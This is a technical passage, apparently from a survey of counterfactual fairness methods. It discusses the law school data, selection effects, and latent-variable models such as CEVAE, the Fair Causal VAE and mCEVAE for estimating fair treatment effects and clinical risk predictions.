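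On the law school data, unfairness jumped as the correlation p moved from 0 to about 0.1, climbed gradually until 0.9 and then rose more steeply. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly misspecified model caused the first jump and numerical instability caused the last rise. At every value of p, the fair predictor had lower measured unfairness than the two baselines, ordinary regressions with and without race.

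The curve should be nearly flat. The LSAT error can be written as ε<sub>L</sub> = kε<sub>G</sub> + η, where η is independent of ε<sub>G</sub>. Model A regresses the LSAT score on race and GPA. Since ε<sub>G</sub> is GPA minus the average GPA for that race, the regression can fully absorb kε<sub>G</sub>, leaving η as the residual. Model A then gets the effect of GPA on the LSAT wrong, but neither ε<sub>G</sub> nor η depends on race, so by the lemma any predictor that uses only these two is fair for any p. Any measured unfairness must come from something else, such as the penalty on large coefficients that Kilbertus and colleagues add to the regression, a term missing from the regression, or numerical error. Correlation would matter in a model without an arrow from race to the LSAT, because the regression could no longer absorb kε<sub>G</sub> and the residual would depend on race.

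The comparison with the baselines is also weaker than it looks, because it uses two different measures. Kilbertus and colleagues measure how much the fair predictor's predictions change when race changes, but for the baselines they measure how far predictions are from those of the fair predictor. A baseline can score badly on the second measure merely because it uses more information than the fair predictor.

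Kilbertus and colleagues repeated the study on a 2014 survey of National Health Service staff in the United Kingdom, predicting health from satisfaction with job, manager and organisation, with race as the sensitive attribute. Three errors have three pairwise correlations, and some combinations of values are impossible. For example, if one error has correlation p with each of the others and those two are uncorrelated, p cannot exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71. They therefore searched for the worst combination by gradient ascent, adjusting the correlations step by step to increase unfairness. The curve had a similar shape and again stayed below both baselines.

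### Who gets into the data

Correlated errors do little harm as long as none of them depends on A. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that in fairness problems the errors usually depend on A because of how people enter the data.

They assume, as nearly all causal fairness models do, that the noise variables are independent of one another and that A shares no cause with the other variables. Together these assumptions imply ignorability, which means that X(a), the features a person would have if A were set to a, is independent of the person's actual A. Random assignment achieves this in trials, so the untreated patients would, on average, have looked like the treated ones if they had received the treatment.

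Sex was not randomly assigned among the law school's applicants. Ignorability would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, their GPAs and LSAT scores would have had the same distribution as those of the women who applied. It would also mean that all of these men would still have gone to college and taken the LSAT. Fawkes and colleagues ask the reader to imagine the same claim about the 1950s, when many of these men would not have gone to college if they had been born female.

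For the sake of argument, they accept ignorability in the general population when A is sex at birth, which is close to random. (They do not accept it for race, because the race a child is born into goes together with the parents' education, income and neighbourhood.) Even so, it can fail among applicants. Let r<sub>a</sub> be the share of group a that is in the data. For people in group a with features x, let s<sub>a</sub>(x) be the chance of being in the data, and s<sub>a′</sub>(x) the chance they would have had as members of group a′. Fawkes and colleagues prove that a model with the two usual assumptions can reproduce the true counterfactuals only if

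$$\frac{s_{a'}(x)}{r_{a'}}=\frac{s_a(x)}{r_a}$$

for every x, a and a′. Belonging to another group may change everyone's chances, but only by the same factor.

Their example of a failure involves a severe disability that halves the time a person can work or study each day. Someone who finishes college with such a disability and does well enough on the LSAT to apply is probably exceptional, and would have done exceptionally well without it. The usual model instead compares this applicant with an average applicant who has no disability.

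For example, suppose talent U is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, the test score equals U, the disability lowers the score by 1, and people apply only if they score at least 2. Applicants without the disability have U = 2 or 3 and an average score of 2.5. Applicants with it all have U = 3 and a score of 2. If the school fits a model to its applicants, the disability appears to lower the score by only half a point, so the model adjusts the score of an applicant with the disability from 2 to 2.5, when the true counterfactual score is 3. Talent and disability are independent in the population but not among applicants, for the same reason that A and U become dependent in the graph A → X ← U once X is known.

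Fawkes and colleagues list three situations in which the usual model could still be right: the data cover everyone, as in a census; selection ignores the features, as in a random sample; or the effects of selection happen to cancel exactly. The law school data do not clearly fit any of these, because people decide whether to apply partly based on their grades and test scores.

Their condition can also be tested. In Adult, a widely used set of census records for predicting income, women enter the dataset at 47.5% of the rate for men. The condition then implies that every woman in the population would have been about 2.1 times as likely to enter if she had been a man. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the condition is false if any kind of woman enters with a probability above 0.475. Adult's makers kept everyone in the census database who met fixed criteria, such as working more than zero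 hours, so women who met them were certain to be included. The condition therefore fails, and no model with the usual assumptions can have the correct counterfactuals for sex in these data.

The threshold is 0.421 for German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank customers, and 0.789 for the law school data. The law school threshold is based on the share of women among the students (43.8%) and in the population (49.7%), although the paper's summary table lists it as 0.753. Fawkes and colleagues do not identify any women above the threshold in either dataset, so the case against the law school model depends on the argument about who applies. They also stress that passing the test is not good evidence for a model.

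The model's counterfactuals might instead describe only people who would have applied whatever their sex, but nobody can tell who these people are. Or they might describe a change of sex at the moment of application. GPA and LSAT scores would then already be fixed, and the school would only need to change the entry on the form. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that the usual model often guarantees only demographic parity in the data.

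### When fairness implies equal distributions

Silva's counterexample about standardised credit scores showed that demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. He agrees with Rosenblatt and Witter that the reverse holds in simple models, and a lemma in the supplement to Kusner and colleagues' paper says when. A counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if

- one can calculate every background variable it uses from A and X, and
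- every observed variable it uses is independent of A given those background variables.

The lemma also relies on the background variables being independent of A, as they are in the law school model.

Level 3 meets the first condition by construction, but level 2 does not, because the school can only report an average over the plausible values of U. If test scores measure knowledge less precisely in one group, the estimates for that group stay closer to the overall mean. The two groups' predictions then have different spreads, even though knowledge has the same spread in both.

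Rosenblatt and Witter's experiment gave the opposite result. The level-2 predictions passed their test of demographic parity (p = 0.95), and the level-3 predictions failed it (p ≈ 6 × 10<sup>−15</sup>). This counts against the level-3 model but does not refute the lemma, because the level-3 residuals were not independent of A. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* argues more generally that, without confounding, a valid test of demographic parity is also a valid test of counterfactual fairness.

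Selection also weakens the implication from counterfactual fairness to demographic parity. Fawkes and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about the general population, all truly counterfactually fair predictors satisfy demographic parity in the data only if ignorability holds in the data. In the numerical example, applicants with the disability have an average talent of 3, compared with 2.5 for those without it. A predictor that recovered U correctly would be counterfactually fair but would rate applicants with the disability higher on average.

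Rosenblatt and Witter also make a practical argument. They adjusted the predictions of an ordinary linear model so that they had the same distribution in every group, either by standardising within each group or by matching ranks. The errors were 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for latent knowledge (level 2), 0.908 for the error terms (level 3) and 0.881 for the unadjusted model. These simple adjustments were more accurate than latent knowledge but less accurate than the error terms.

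The adjustments also preserve the order of people within each group. By contrast, when Rosenblatt and Witter plotted 40 randomly chosen Black men from the data, the men's order changed greatly between Kusner and colleagues' levels. Rosenblatt and Witter think that a student who does better than another under the same unfair conditions should also do better once those conditions are gone. But members of a group do not all face the same conditions. If discrimination held back one student more than another, a correct adjustment may have to reverse their order.

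They acknowledge that keeping the order can conflict with counterfactual fairness, and give an example in which charm u is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The predictor returns u for short people and 1 − u for tall people. If the observed data carry no information about u, each person has an even chance of a good prediction at either height, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. Yet with u held fixed, changing a person's height always reverses the prediction. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter definition that excludes this predictor by requiring the two predictions to be equal with probability 1, but they preferred the original. A predictor that uses only U satisfies both definitions.

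Silva gives a case in which parity seems to be enough for counterfactual fairness. Scores follow X = A + ε, with A and ε normally distributed, and a bank wants a linear predictor that is independent of A. The bank will end up with a multiple of X − A, which is ε, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. But this works only because the equation gives a person the same ε in every group. If each person had a different ε for each group, the data could look the same, and no experiment could distinguish the two cases.

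### Parity at each level of knowledge

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* connects the two criteria in another way, by showing that counterfactual fairness in its model is equivalent to demographic parity conditional on U. Among students with the same knowledge, predictions must have the same distribution in every group. The proof assumes that U is independent of A, that A and X together determine U, and that random noise is drawn again in the counterfactual. For example, a student whose homework suffered because of a noisy neighbour may have a quiet neighbour in the counterfactual.

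A simulation in the paper shows why equalising the groups' overall distributions of predictions is not enough. The main feature rises with U in one group and falls with U in the other. Equalising the overall distributions matches the highest predictions in one group with the highest in the other, so it pairs people with high U with people with low U. It reduced the measure of unfairness at equal U from 0.33 to 0.08, while equalising the distributions at each value of U reduced it to 0.0005.

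The method starts from any existing predictor f and adjusts its output, without retraining it. Let F<sub>u,a</sub> be the cumulative distribution of f's predictions among people in group a with U = u. The fair prediction is

$$\hat{Y}=\sum_{a'}P(A=a')\,F^{-1}_{u,a'}\big(F_{u,a}(f(x,a))\big)$$

Suppose a student's prediction is at the 70th percentile among students of the same race and the same knowledge. The method takes the 70th-percentile prediction in every racial group at that level of knowledge and averages these values, weighting each group by its share of the population. With two equally large groups and values of 3.0 and 3.2, the student gets 3.1. This is an optimal transport method: it makes the groups' distributions equal at each level of knowledge while changing the predictions as little as possible in squared distance. If f is the best unconstrained predictor, the result is the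 most accurate predictor that satisfies the condition.

Because U is continuous, hardly any two students share the same value, so the method divides U's range into intervals and compares students within each. Narrow intervals come closer to the condition but contain fewer students. With the best width, the paper's bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly as n<sup>−1/3</sup>, where n is the number of people, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data. A school may also accept less than full fairness. Averaging the best unconstrained prediction and the fair one leaves a quarter of the original unfairness and adds a quarter of the squared error that full fairness would add.

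The law school experiment compares Black and White students and uses U from the level-2 model. The table gives results relative to an unconstrained predictor, whose value is 1 in each column.

| Predictor | Root mean squared error | Gap between groups at equal U | Overall gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent knowledge only | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Parity overall | 1.052 | 0.0880 | 0.0046 |
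| Parity at each level of U | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |

Enforcing parity at each level of latent knowledge U removes about 99% of the gap at equal knowledge and raises the error by 5.4%, compared with 8.6% for predicting from U alone. The increase is smaller because the method still uses information in a student's LSAT score that U doesn't capture.

A law school might not get the same accuracy when predicting for applicants. According to the paper's appendix, the experiment estimates each student's U from the GPA, the LSAT score and the first-year average. The first-year average is the outcome being predicted, so it isn't available when the student applies. The theory also assumes that the features determine U, but in the level-2 model they only limit its plausible values, so the experiment uses the mean of those values.

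The quality of U matters even more. When U came from an ordinary VAE, it carried information about race, so predicting from U alone left 69% of the overall gap between Black and White students, and the new method left 77%. Adding a penalty for dependence on race largely removed this gap, but such penalties have the problems already described.

The paper also compares its method with that of Zhou and colleagues, using a latent variable from the latter's VAE. It measures how much each student's prediction changes when race changes and everything else, including luck, stays the same. The change was 0.136 for the unconstrained predictor, 0.148 for the new method and zero for Zhou and colleagues' method, which had a higher error (1.057 against 1.038). The latent values in this test were highly clustered, which violates one of the new method's assumptions. But fresh noise could produce such a result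 even if the assumption held, because the method gives students of equal knowledge the same distribution of predictions in every group without guaranteeing that any individual student's prediction stays the same.

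## Infant health data: the sensitive attribute as a confounder of treatment and outcome

The law school only had to predict grades. Hospitals, lenders and police forces also decide what to do, and their records show only the outcome of the decision they made. To learn from such records whether a treatment works, one has to account for why only some people got it. Louizos, Shalit and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models*, built a variational autoencoder for this problem, and Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness through Causal Awareness*, added a sensitive attribute to it. In both papers, a treatment T can be any action, such as a medicine, a loan or a police patrol.

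### Proxies for a hidden confounder

Suppose we want to know the effect of a medicine T on health Y. Socioeconomic status U affects both which medicines patients can get and how healthy they are, so it confounds the relationship between T and Y. The data don't include U, but they do include proxies for it, which are features that partly reflect it, such as zip code and job type.

Adjusting for a proxy is not equivalent to adjusting for the confounder itself. The numbers below illustrate an example from Louizos and colleagues. Half of all patients are wealthy, and 80% of the wealthy but only 20% of the poor take a drug. Poor patients recover only if they take it, and wealthy patients only if they don't. If everyone took the drug, half would recover, but only 20% of those who actually took it recovered, because most of them were wealthy. If zip code matches wealth for 80% of patients, calculating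 the recovery rate among drug-takers in each type of zip code and averaging the two gives 28%. This is closer to 50% but still too low, because each type of zip code contains both wealthy and poor patients.

The causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE) tries to infer U from the proxies and adjust for that instead. Its decoder has three parts, which generate the features from U, the treatment from U, and the outcome from U and T. Its encoder infers U from all three. After training, the distribution of outcomes under the treatment, for a patient with features x, is

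$$p(y\mid x, do(T=1))=\int p(y\mid T=1,u)\,p(u\mid x)\,du$$

where do(T = 1) stands for an intervention that sets T to 1. The formula takes the outcomes of treated patients at each value of U and weights them by how plausible that value is for this patient. Louizos and colleagues prove that it gives the right effect if the model has recovered the joint distribution of U, X, T and Y. The proof takes a few lines, and the difficulty lies in the "if".

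Louizos and colleagues tested CEVAE on 11,984 pairs of same-sex American twins who both weighed less than 2 kg at birth. The treatment is being the heavier twin, so each pair's records show the outcome both with and without treatment. Within a year, 18.9% of the lighter twins and 16.4% of the heavier ones died. The researchers hid one twin from each pair, choosing which one mainly by the length of the pregnancy, and replaced that length with three noisy copies. As they added noise, CEVAE's predictions for the hidden twins got worse more slowly than those of logistic regression and an ordinary neural network. Its estimate of the average effect stayed fairly accurate even when the copies were pure noise, perhaps because other features in the data, such as a condition that leads to early birth, acted as proxies.

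### Adding the sensitive attribute

Madras and colleagues use policing as an example of their problem. In this example, A is the majority race of a neighbourhood, T is whether police are present on a given day, Y is the number of recorded arrests and X is a set of neighbourhood statistics. Race may affect both where the police go and how many people they arrest there, so A confounds the relationship between T and Y.

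One could give A to CEVAE as another feature, but the model would then treat race as a noisy trace of U. The Fair Causal VAE instead makes A a confounder alongside U:

$$\begin{aligned} U&=f_U(\varepsilon_U), \qquad A=f_A(\varepsilon_A)\\ X&=f_X(U,A,\varepsilon_X)\\ T&=f_T(U,A,\varepsilon_T)\\ Y&=f_Y(U,A,T,\varepsilon_Y)\end{aligned}$$

The ε terms are independent noise. The joint distribution factorises in the same way:

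$$p(u,a,x,t,y)=p(u)\,p(a)\,p(x\mid u,a)\,p(t\mid u,a)\,p(y\mid u,a,t)$$

The prior p(u) is a standard normal distribution, and neural networks compute the last three factors. The outcome network has a separate branch for each of the four combinations of A and T, so the treatment can work differently in each group.

The encoder q(u | x, a) uses only the features and the attribute. CEVAE's encoder also needs T and Y, which nobody knows yet for a new patient, so it relies on two extra networks to predict them. Madras and colleagues left T and Y out and saw little change in performance. They train the model by maximising

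$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{q(u_i\mid x_i,a_i)}\big[\log p(x_i\mid u_i,a_i)+\log p(t_i\mid u_i,a_i)+\log p(y_i\mid u_i,a_i,t_i)+\log p(u_i)-\log q(u_i\mid x_i,a_i)\big]$$

This is the usual VAE bound plus two terms that measure how well the model reproduces the treatment and the outcome. If T and Y carry information about U that X and A lack, the simpler encoder can't match the exact distribution of U, and the bound stays loose.

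The model assumes that U is independent of A, which seems wrong if U includes socioeconomic status, since status often differs by race. Madras and colleagues answer that U can represent only the part of socioeconomic status that does not depend on A, while the networks reconstruct status from U and A together. Two mothers of different races with the same U may then have different status. Estimates of a treatment's effect can still account for both parts of status, because every network that uses status receives both U and A. A predictor that uses only U, like the one based on latent knowledge in the law school example, would lose the part that depends on race.

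### One graph, two questions

In this model, the sensitive attribute A affects the treatment T, and both affect the outcome Y. A therefore confounds the effect of T on Y, and T mediates part of the effect of A on Y.

Most of the numbers in this example come from the simulation that Madras and colleagues use to test their model. Changing A from 0 to 1 lowers the chance of treatment from about 70% to 40% and, for a given treatment, raises the outcome by 6. Suppose also that treatment raises the outcome by 4, that the two groups are equally large, and that U has no effect.

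- Treated people score only 2.2 higher than untreated people on average, because fewer of them have A = 1. Comparing people within each group gives the correct effect of treatment, 4.
- People with A = 1 score 4.8 higher than people with A = 0. This is the correct total effect of A: 6 directly, minus 1.2 because fewer of them get treated. Comparing only people with the same treatment gives 6, which leaves out the mediated part.

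A hospital should therefore adjust for the sensitive attribute A when estimating the effect of the treatment T, but it should not adjust for T when estimating the total effect of A. The hospital could still use A to decide whom to treat after making either estimate, just as the university's predictions still depended on gender after adjusting for it.

### Estimating effects in the infant health data

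The Infant Health and Development Program was a randomised trial of intensive child care and home visits for premature babies with low birth weight. Researchers have turned it into a standard benchmark by keeping the real features and simulating the outcomes, so they know the true effect of treatment on each child. The benchmark is still in use, and *B-SLIM* (2026) describes a version with 747 children and 25 features.

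Madras and colleagues chose the mother's race, coded as white or non-white, as A. They simulated each child's treatment under both values of A, and each child's outcome under all four combinations of A and T. Birth weight affected both treatment and outcome, and they hid it from the models. To make the problem harder, they also removed head size, the feature most correlated with birth weight, and then the number of weeks the child was born early.

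They ran each model with 500 random seeds. The table gives the root mean squared difference between the estimated and true effects, so lower is better.

| Model | A on Y, no proxies removed | A on Y, two removed | T on Y, no proxies removed | T on Y, two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neural network, no latent variable | 3.28 | 4.30 | 4.51 | 6.03 |
| Four networks, one for each A and T | 3.71 | 4.59 | 4.58 | 5.77 |
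| CEVAE with A as an ordinary feature | 3.04 | 4.19 | 3.80 | 5.46 |
| Fair Causal VAE | 2.78 | 3.95 | 3.81 | 5.39 |

The Fair Causal VAE estimates the effect of A on the outcome with about 9% less error than CEVAE, or 6% less with two proxies removed. The two models have nearly the same error for the effect of the treatment.

CEVAE probably does worse on A because it computes counterfactuals by changing A in the input and running the encoder again, so the inferred U can change along with A. In Pearl's terms, it performs abduction with a false value of A for the child. Madras and colleagues also suspect that the separate branches for A help their own model. They found about one extra bit of information in CEVAE's latent variable, which they take as a sign that the variable encodes some information about A.

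The figures for the Fair Causal VAE come from a version that does not use A to infer U or to reconstruct the features. The version that uses A for both did slightly worse (2.88 and 4.07 for the effect of A). Using A should help if A affects the features, but in this simulation a child's features stay the same when A changes. The experiment therefore does not test the arrow from A to X, which caused most of the problems in the red-car example.

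Madras and colleagues also estimated the effect of A on treatment, and all the models had errors between 0.66 and 0.68. These errors are close to the best possible, because the simulation draws a child's treatment at random and separately for each value of A, with chances of around 70% and 40%. Even someone who knew the exact chances would have an error of about 0.66. The same randomness probably causes part of the error in the estimated effect of A on Y, since treatment affects the outcome.

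Results on this benchmark also depend on how the simulated outcomes were designed. Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, found that characteristics of the original version favour some algorithms over others. The simulation here makes A a confounder of treatment and outcome, an assumption built into the Fair Causal VAE but not CEVAE.

### From effects to decisions

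Madras and colleagues then turned each model into a policy that predicts each child's outcome with and without treatment, given the features and A, and assigns the option with the better predicted outcome. They measured each policy's regret, which is how far its average outcome falls short of the best achievable. They measured fairness by the accuracy gap, the difference between the two racial groups in how often the policy assigns the right treatment.

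| Model | Regret, no proxies removed | Regret, two removed | Accuracy gap, no proxies removed | Accuracy gap, two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neural network, no latent variable | 0.37 | 0.81 | 4.2 points | 6.2 points |
| CEVAE with A as an ordinary feature | 0.21 | 0.59 | 3.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Fair Causal VAE | 0.19 | 0.55 | 3.0 points | 4.7 points |

The Fair Causal VAE does best on both measures, though its lead over CEVAE is small. But the accuracy gap doesn't measure whether the policy depends on race. A policy that treated every child of one race and no child of the other would have no gap if those were the right choices.

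The simulation also has no conflict between good outcomes and equal treatment. A raises the outcome by 6 whether or not the child is treated, so the better option for children with the same features and birth weight doesn't depend on race. If the treatment had helped one group and harmed the other, a policy that took A as an input would have assigned treatment by race, and would have done so more reliably as its effect estimates improved.

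Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, argue that the policy with the best average outcome is usually unfair, so fairness has to be imposed separately, and they distinguish two kinds. Action fairness means that the policy doesn't use A and that its recommendations are independent of A, which is demographic parity applied to decisions. Value fairness concerns how people fare under the policy. It can, for example, limit the difference in average outcomes between groups. A policy can satisfy one and fail the other. If a scholarship helps one group more, awarding it at equal rates produces unequal benefits. For action fairness, Frauen and colleagues train a network to turn the features into a representation from which a second network cannot predict A, and use only that representation as the policy's input. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable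 Policy Learning* (2025) likewise makes the features independent of the sensitive attribute before learning a policy.

Madras and colleagues suggest a different remedy, which they did not test. A policy could assess everyone as if they had the same value of A, which they say would satisfy counterfactual fairness. That depends on whether the policy infers U before or after it changes A. In the red-car example, an insurer that infers U using the driver's actual group, and only then sets A to 0, predicts 3 whichever group the driver belongs to. If it sets A to 0 first, it wrongly infers U = 3 from the driver's X = 3 and predicts 9, but in the other group the same driver would have had X = 1 and a prediction of 3.

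### When proxies are enough

All of this depends on the model estimating the effects correctly. Madras and colleagues extend the CEVAE theorem to their own graph, showing that a model that recovers the joint distribution of U, A, X, T and Y also recovers the effects of T on Y, A on T and A on Y. This requires the features to include a proxy for every hidden confounder.

Suppose doctors preferred to treat children whose families could support them at home, and these children did better regardless of treatment. If no feature reflects family support, the model can't infer it, and the estimated treatment effect will include some of the benefit of that support. Adding more children to the data would not correct this error, and the model could still fit the data well. Madras and colleagues recommend collecting more proxies if one suspects this problem. They leave open how a missing proxy affects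 fairness, since that depends on which confounder is missing and which proxies remain.

A single proxy is not enough in general. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, prove that two can be, under these conditions:

- The two proxies are independent of each other once U is known.
- One proxy has no direct effect on the outcome, and the treatment has no direct link to the other.
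- Each proxy has at least as many categories as U, and the two are sufficiently related. If both have two values, they must be correlated among the treated and among the untreated, which one can check in the data.

In the drug example, suppose job type also matches wealth for 80% of patients, independently of zip code once wealth is known. The method of Miao and colleagues weights the two types of zip code so that drug-takers have the same mix of jobs as the whole population. In the poor zip codes, half of the drug-takers have good jobs, the same share as in the population, so these zip codes get all the weight. Half of the drug-takers there recovered, so the method's estimate is 50%, which is correct even though the method doesn't identify which patients are wealthy. Recovering the complete latent model, as the theorem about CEVAE requires, generally takes three independent proxies, which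 is why Louizos and colleagues made three noisy copies in the twins data.

One proxy can be enough to identify the effect if the distribution of its noise is known. Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald (2026), in *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable*, prove this for most common kinds of noise when the proxy equals a one-to-one function of U plus independent noise. If the proxies are too weak for any of these results, upper and lower bounds on the effect may be the most one can get, as *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023) argues.

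### Does the autoencoder find the effect?

A VAE cannot recover U exactly, because rotating the latent variable leaves the fit unchanged. But Vollmer and colleagues prove that adjusting for any one-to-one transformation of U gives the same treatment effect as adjusting for U, so exact recovery isn't needed to estimate it. The failures that Rissanen and Marttinen found in CEVAE have other causes.

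One source of error is a latent variable of the wrong type. When the true confounder was binary and CEVAE assumed it was normally distributed, the model's estimates were reasonable but did not converge to the correct effect as the data grew.

The other arises when the features are correlated for reasons unrelated to the confounder. Rissanen and Marttinen gave CEVAE two proxies and an exact copy of each. Reconstructing the proxies then counted twice in the training bound, so the model could do best by storing the proxies themselves in its latent variable. Its estimate of the effect became the same as the estimate from adjusting for the proxies directly, the mistake that gave 28% in the drug example.

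Rissanen and Marttinen found the same problem in the infant health data. They hid one feature, simulated treatment and outcome from it, and used a generative model to create data for more children than the original 747. As the sample grew, CEVAE's estimate converged to the one from direct adjustment. Giving less weight to reconstructing the features sometimes fixed this, but choosing the right weight would require already knowing the effect. The Fair Causal VAE has the same reconstruction term, and features such as head size and weeks born early may well be correlated for reasons other than birth weight. Rissanen and Marttinen didn't test this model, but they list it among those for which the question is open.

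Later tests of CEVAE gave mixed results. Vollmer and colleagues tested it on simulated data with 2,000 people and one noisy proxy. When all variables were normally distributed, CEVAE's median squared error was 0.268, worse than the 0.207 from simply adjusting for the proxy. When the treatment had only two values, as in the infant health data, CEVAE's error was 0.006, compared with 0.460 for adjusting for the proxy. Their own method, which uses the known distribution of the proxy's noise, had an error of 0.024 in the first case and 0.004 in the second.

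Wu and Fukumizu (2021), in *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models*, call most VAE methods for estimating treatment effects ad hoc and propose one whose latent variable can be identified from the data, up to simple transformations. However, their proof that it recovers the correct effect assumes there are no hidden confounders, whereas CEVAE was designed to handle them.

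Researchers are still extending CEVAE, for example by using a VAE for confounders shared by everyone in a cluster (*Causal Machine Learning for Multilevel Studies with Unmeasured Cluster-Level Covariates*, 2026). But a larger or newer network still needs suitable proxies. In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) simulated a set of causal systems and changed only which variables the estimators were given: the confounder itself, two proxies for it, or other helpful variables. None of the large pre-trained causal models did best in every setting. A general-purpose predictor combined with the right identification formula for each setting was competitive with them and beat several. This favours working out what the available proxies can identify before choosing a network.

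## Hospital records: forcing the latent variable to be independent of the attribute

CEVAE and the Fair Causal VAE estimate what a treatment would do for a patient. Hospitals also use models that only predict outcomes, such as how likely a newly admitted patient is to stay for a week or more, or to die before leaving. Checking such a prediction for counterfactual fairness requires the record the same patient would have had as a member of another group. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Duan and colleagues, 2019) modified CEVAE to generate these records. Kim and colleagues later called the modified model mCEVAE.

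### What the model assumes

The model has no treatment. The sensitive attribute A and the latent variable U together cause both the patient's record X and the outcome Y:

$$p(u,a,x,y)=p(u)\,p(a)\,p(x\mid u,a)\,p(y\mid u,a)$$

A is therefore a confounder of X and Y, as gender was in the university example. There is no arrow from X to Y, even though diabetes surely affects how long someone stays in hospital, because X contains only the codes in a record. The model treats a recorded diagnosis of diabetes as a sign of the patient's health, which depends on U and A.

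As with latent knowledge in the law school model, U is independent of A by assumption. If diabetes is more common in one racial group, the model therefore has to represent that difference through the arrows from A, along with the effects of poverty, worse care and every other mediator. Changing a patient's race in the model changes all of these at once.

### The training loss

An encoder estimates q(u | x, a), and two decoders reconstruct the record and the outcome. Training minimises

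$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(u\mid x,a)}\big[\lambda_x\log p(x\mid u,a)+\lambda_y\log p(y\mid u,a)\big]+\lambda_1 D\big(q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_{k}D\big(q(u\mid a_k)\,\|\,p(u)\big)$$

where D measures how far apart two distributions are and the λs are weights. The first two terms reward accurate reconstruction of X and Y.

The term with λ<sub>1</sub> replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence of an ordinary VAE. A model can reduce that divergence to zero by assigning every patient the same distribution over U, the prior, but then U carries no information about any patient. The λ<sub>1</sub> term compares the prior only with the pooled codes of all patients, so individual patients can keep distinct codes.

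The term with λ<sub>2</sub> makes the same comparison separately for each group. If the codes in every group follow the prior, U is independent of A. This kind of penalty goes back to *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015). In that model, too, the prior is independent of A, but information about A can still leak into the codes, particularly if the outcome is correlated with A.

For D, Pfohl and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues use in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012) to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. To define it, take a function's average value on each sample and find the difference. The discrepancy is the largest such difference that any function from a class of smooth functions can produce. A formula gives this maximum without a search for the function, using a kernel k that scores how similar two points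 are. The kernel here is Gaussian, so the score is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. To estimate the squared discrepancy, one adds together the average similarity within each of the two samples, then subtracts twice the average similarity between them (*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, 2026).

For example, suppose one sample contains the codes 0 and 1, the other contains 2 and 3, and k(u, u′) = exp(−(u − u′)²/2). The similarity within each sample is 0.607 and the average similarity between them is 0.222. The squared discrepancy is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.77. Two large samples from the same distribution would have a squared discrepancy close to zero. The measure also detects differences in spread and shape, which a comparison of means does not.

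Pfohl and colleagues compute the penalty on batches of 512 patients. Black patients make up 4% of their data, so a typical batch contains about 20 of them. That is a small sample for checking the distribution of U, which has 128 dimensions in this model.

### When the outcome would also have been different

Unlike a loan, which every applicant wants, a high risk score is not a benefit in itself. Doctors may miss an illness if the score is too low, or treat the patient unnecessarily if it is too high. Pfohl and colleagues therefore assume that patients need accurate predictions, which counterfactual fairness can prevent. Suppose a patient with diabetes has a 30% chance of a long stay. If the same person had belonged to another group, they would not have had diabetes and the chance would have been 10%. Counterfactual fairness requires the same prediction in both cases, so the prediction must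 be wrong in at least one.

Pfohl and colleagues start instead from equalized odds, a group criterion that requires the same rate of false positives and the same rate of false negatives in every group. A perfect predictor satisfies it. Their version for individuals, called individual equalized counterfactual odds, requires

$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=v\mid Y_{A\leftarrow a}=y,\,A=a,\,X=x\big)=P\big(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=v\mid Y_{A\leftarrow a'}=y,\,A=a,\,X=x\big)$$

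for every possible prediction v and outcome y.

They explain this as counterfactual fairness restricted to cases where the actual and counterfactual outcomes match. If the outcome would have changed with the patient's race, the prediction may change too. A perfect predictor passes, although counterfactual fairness rules it out whenever A causes Y. (The formula is not quite the same as the explanation. Each side conditions on its own outcome, so the two sides can describe different sets of patients, and even a predictor that uses only U can fail.)

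The criterion allows any effect of A that shows up in the outcome, even if it is unjust. If Black patients stay longer because they receive worse care, an accurate predictor may reproduce the difference. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions ignore possible past discrimination in the recorded outcomes.

They train the predictor on a loss with three parts:

- the error in predicting the patient's actual outcome;
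- the error in predicting the outcome that the VAE generates for the same patient in each other group;
- a fairness penalty, which is the squared difference between the log-odds of the actual and counterfactual predictions, counted only when the two outcomes are the same.

In practice, the predictor's inputs are U and A, which makes the penalty stricter than the criterion. The VAE draws the counterfactual outcome at random, and U and A don't determine whether it will match the actual one. For patients like the one with diabetes, the outcomes match 66% of the time (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9), and the penalty pushes the two predictions together each time they do. It reaches zero only if the prediction doesn't depend on A for any patient. That is ordinary counterfactual fairness within the model, so a strong penalty removes the differences in prediction that the new criterion was supposed to allow.

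### Results for 129,633 patients

The data came from Stanford Medicine and covered 129,633 adults admitted since 2010 for more than 24 hours. The models made predictions as of 11:59 p.m. on the night of admission. They used 368,117 yes-or-no features, most of which recorded whether a diagnosis, prescription, procedure or test order had ever appeared in the patient's record. A fifth of the patients stayed for at least seven days, and 2.3% died in hospital. Pfohl and colleagues trained a separate VAE and predictor for each combination of outcome and sensitive attribute (race, sex or age).

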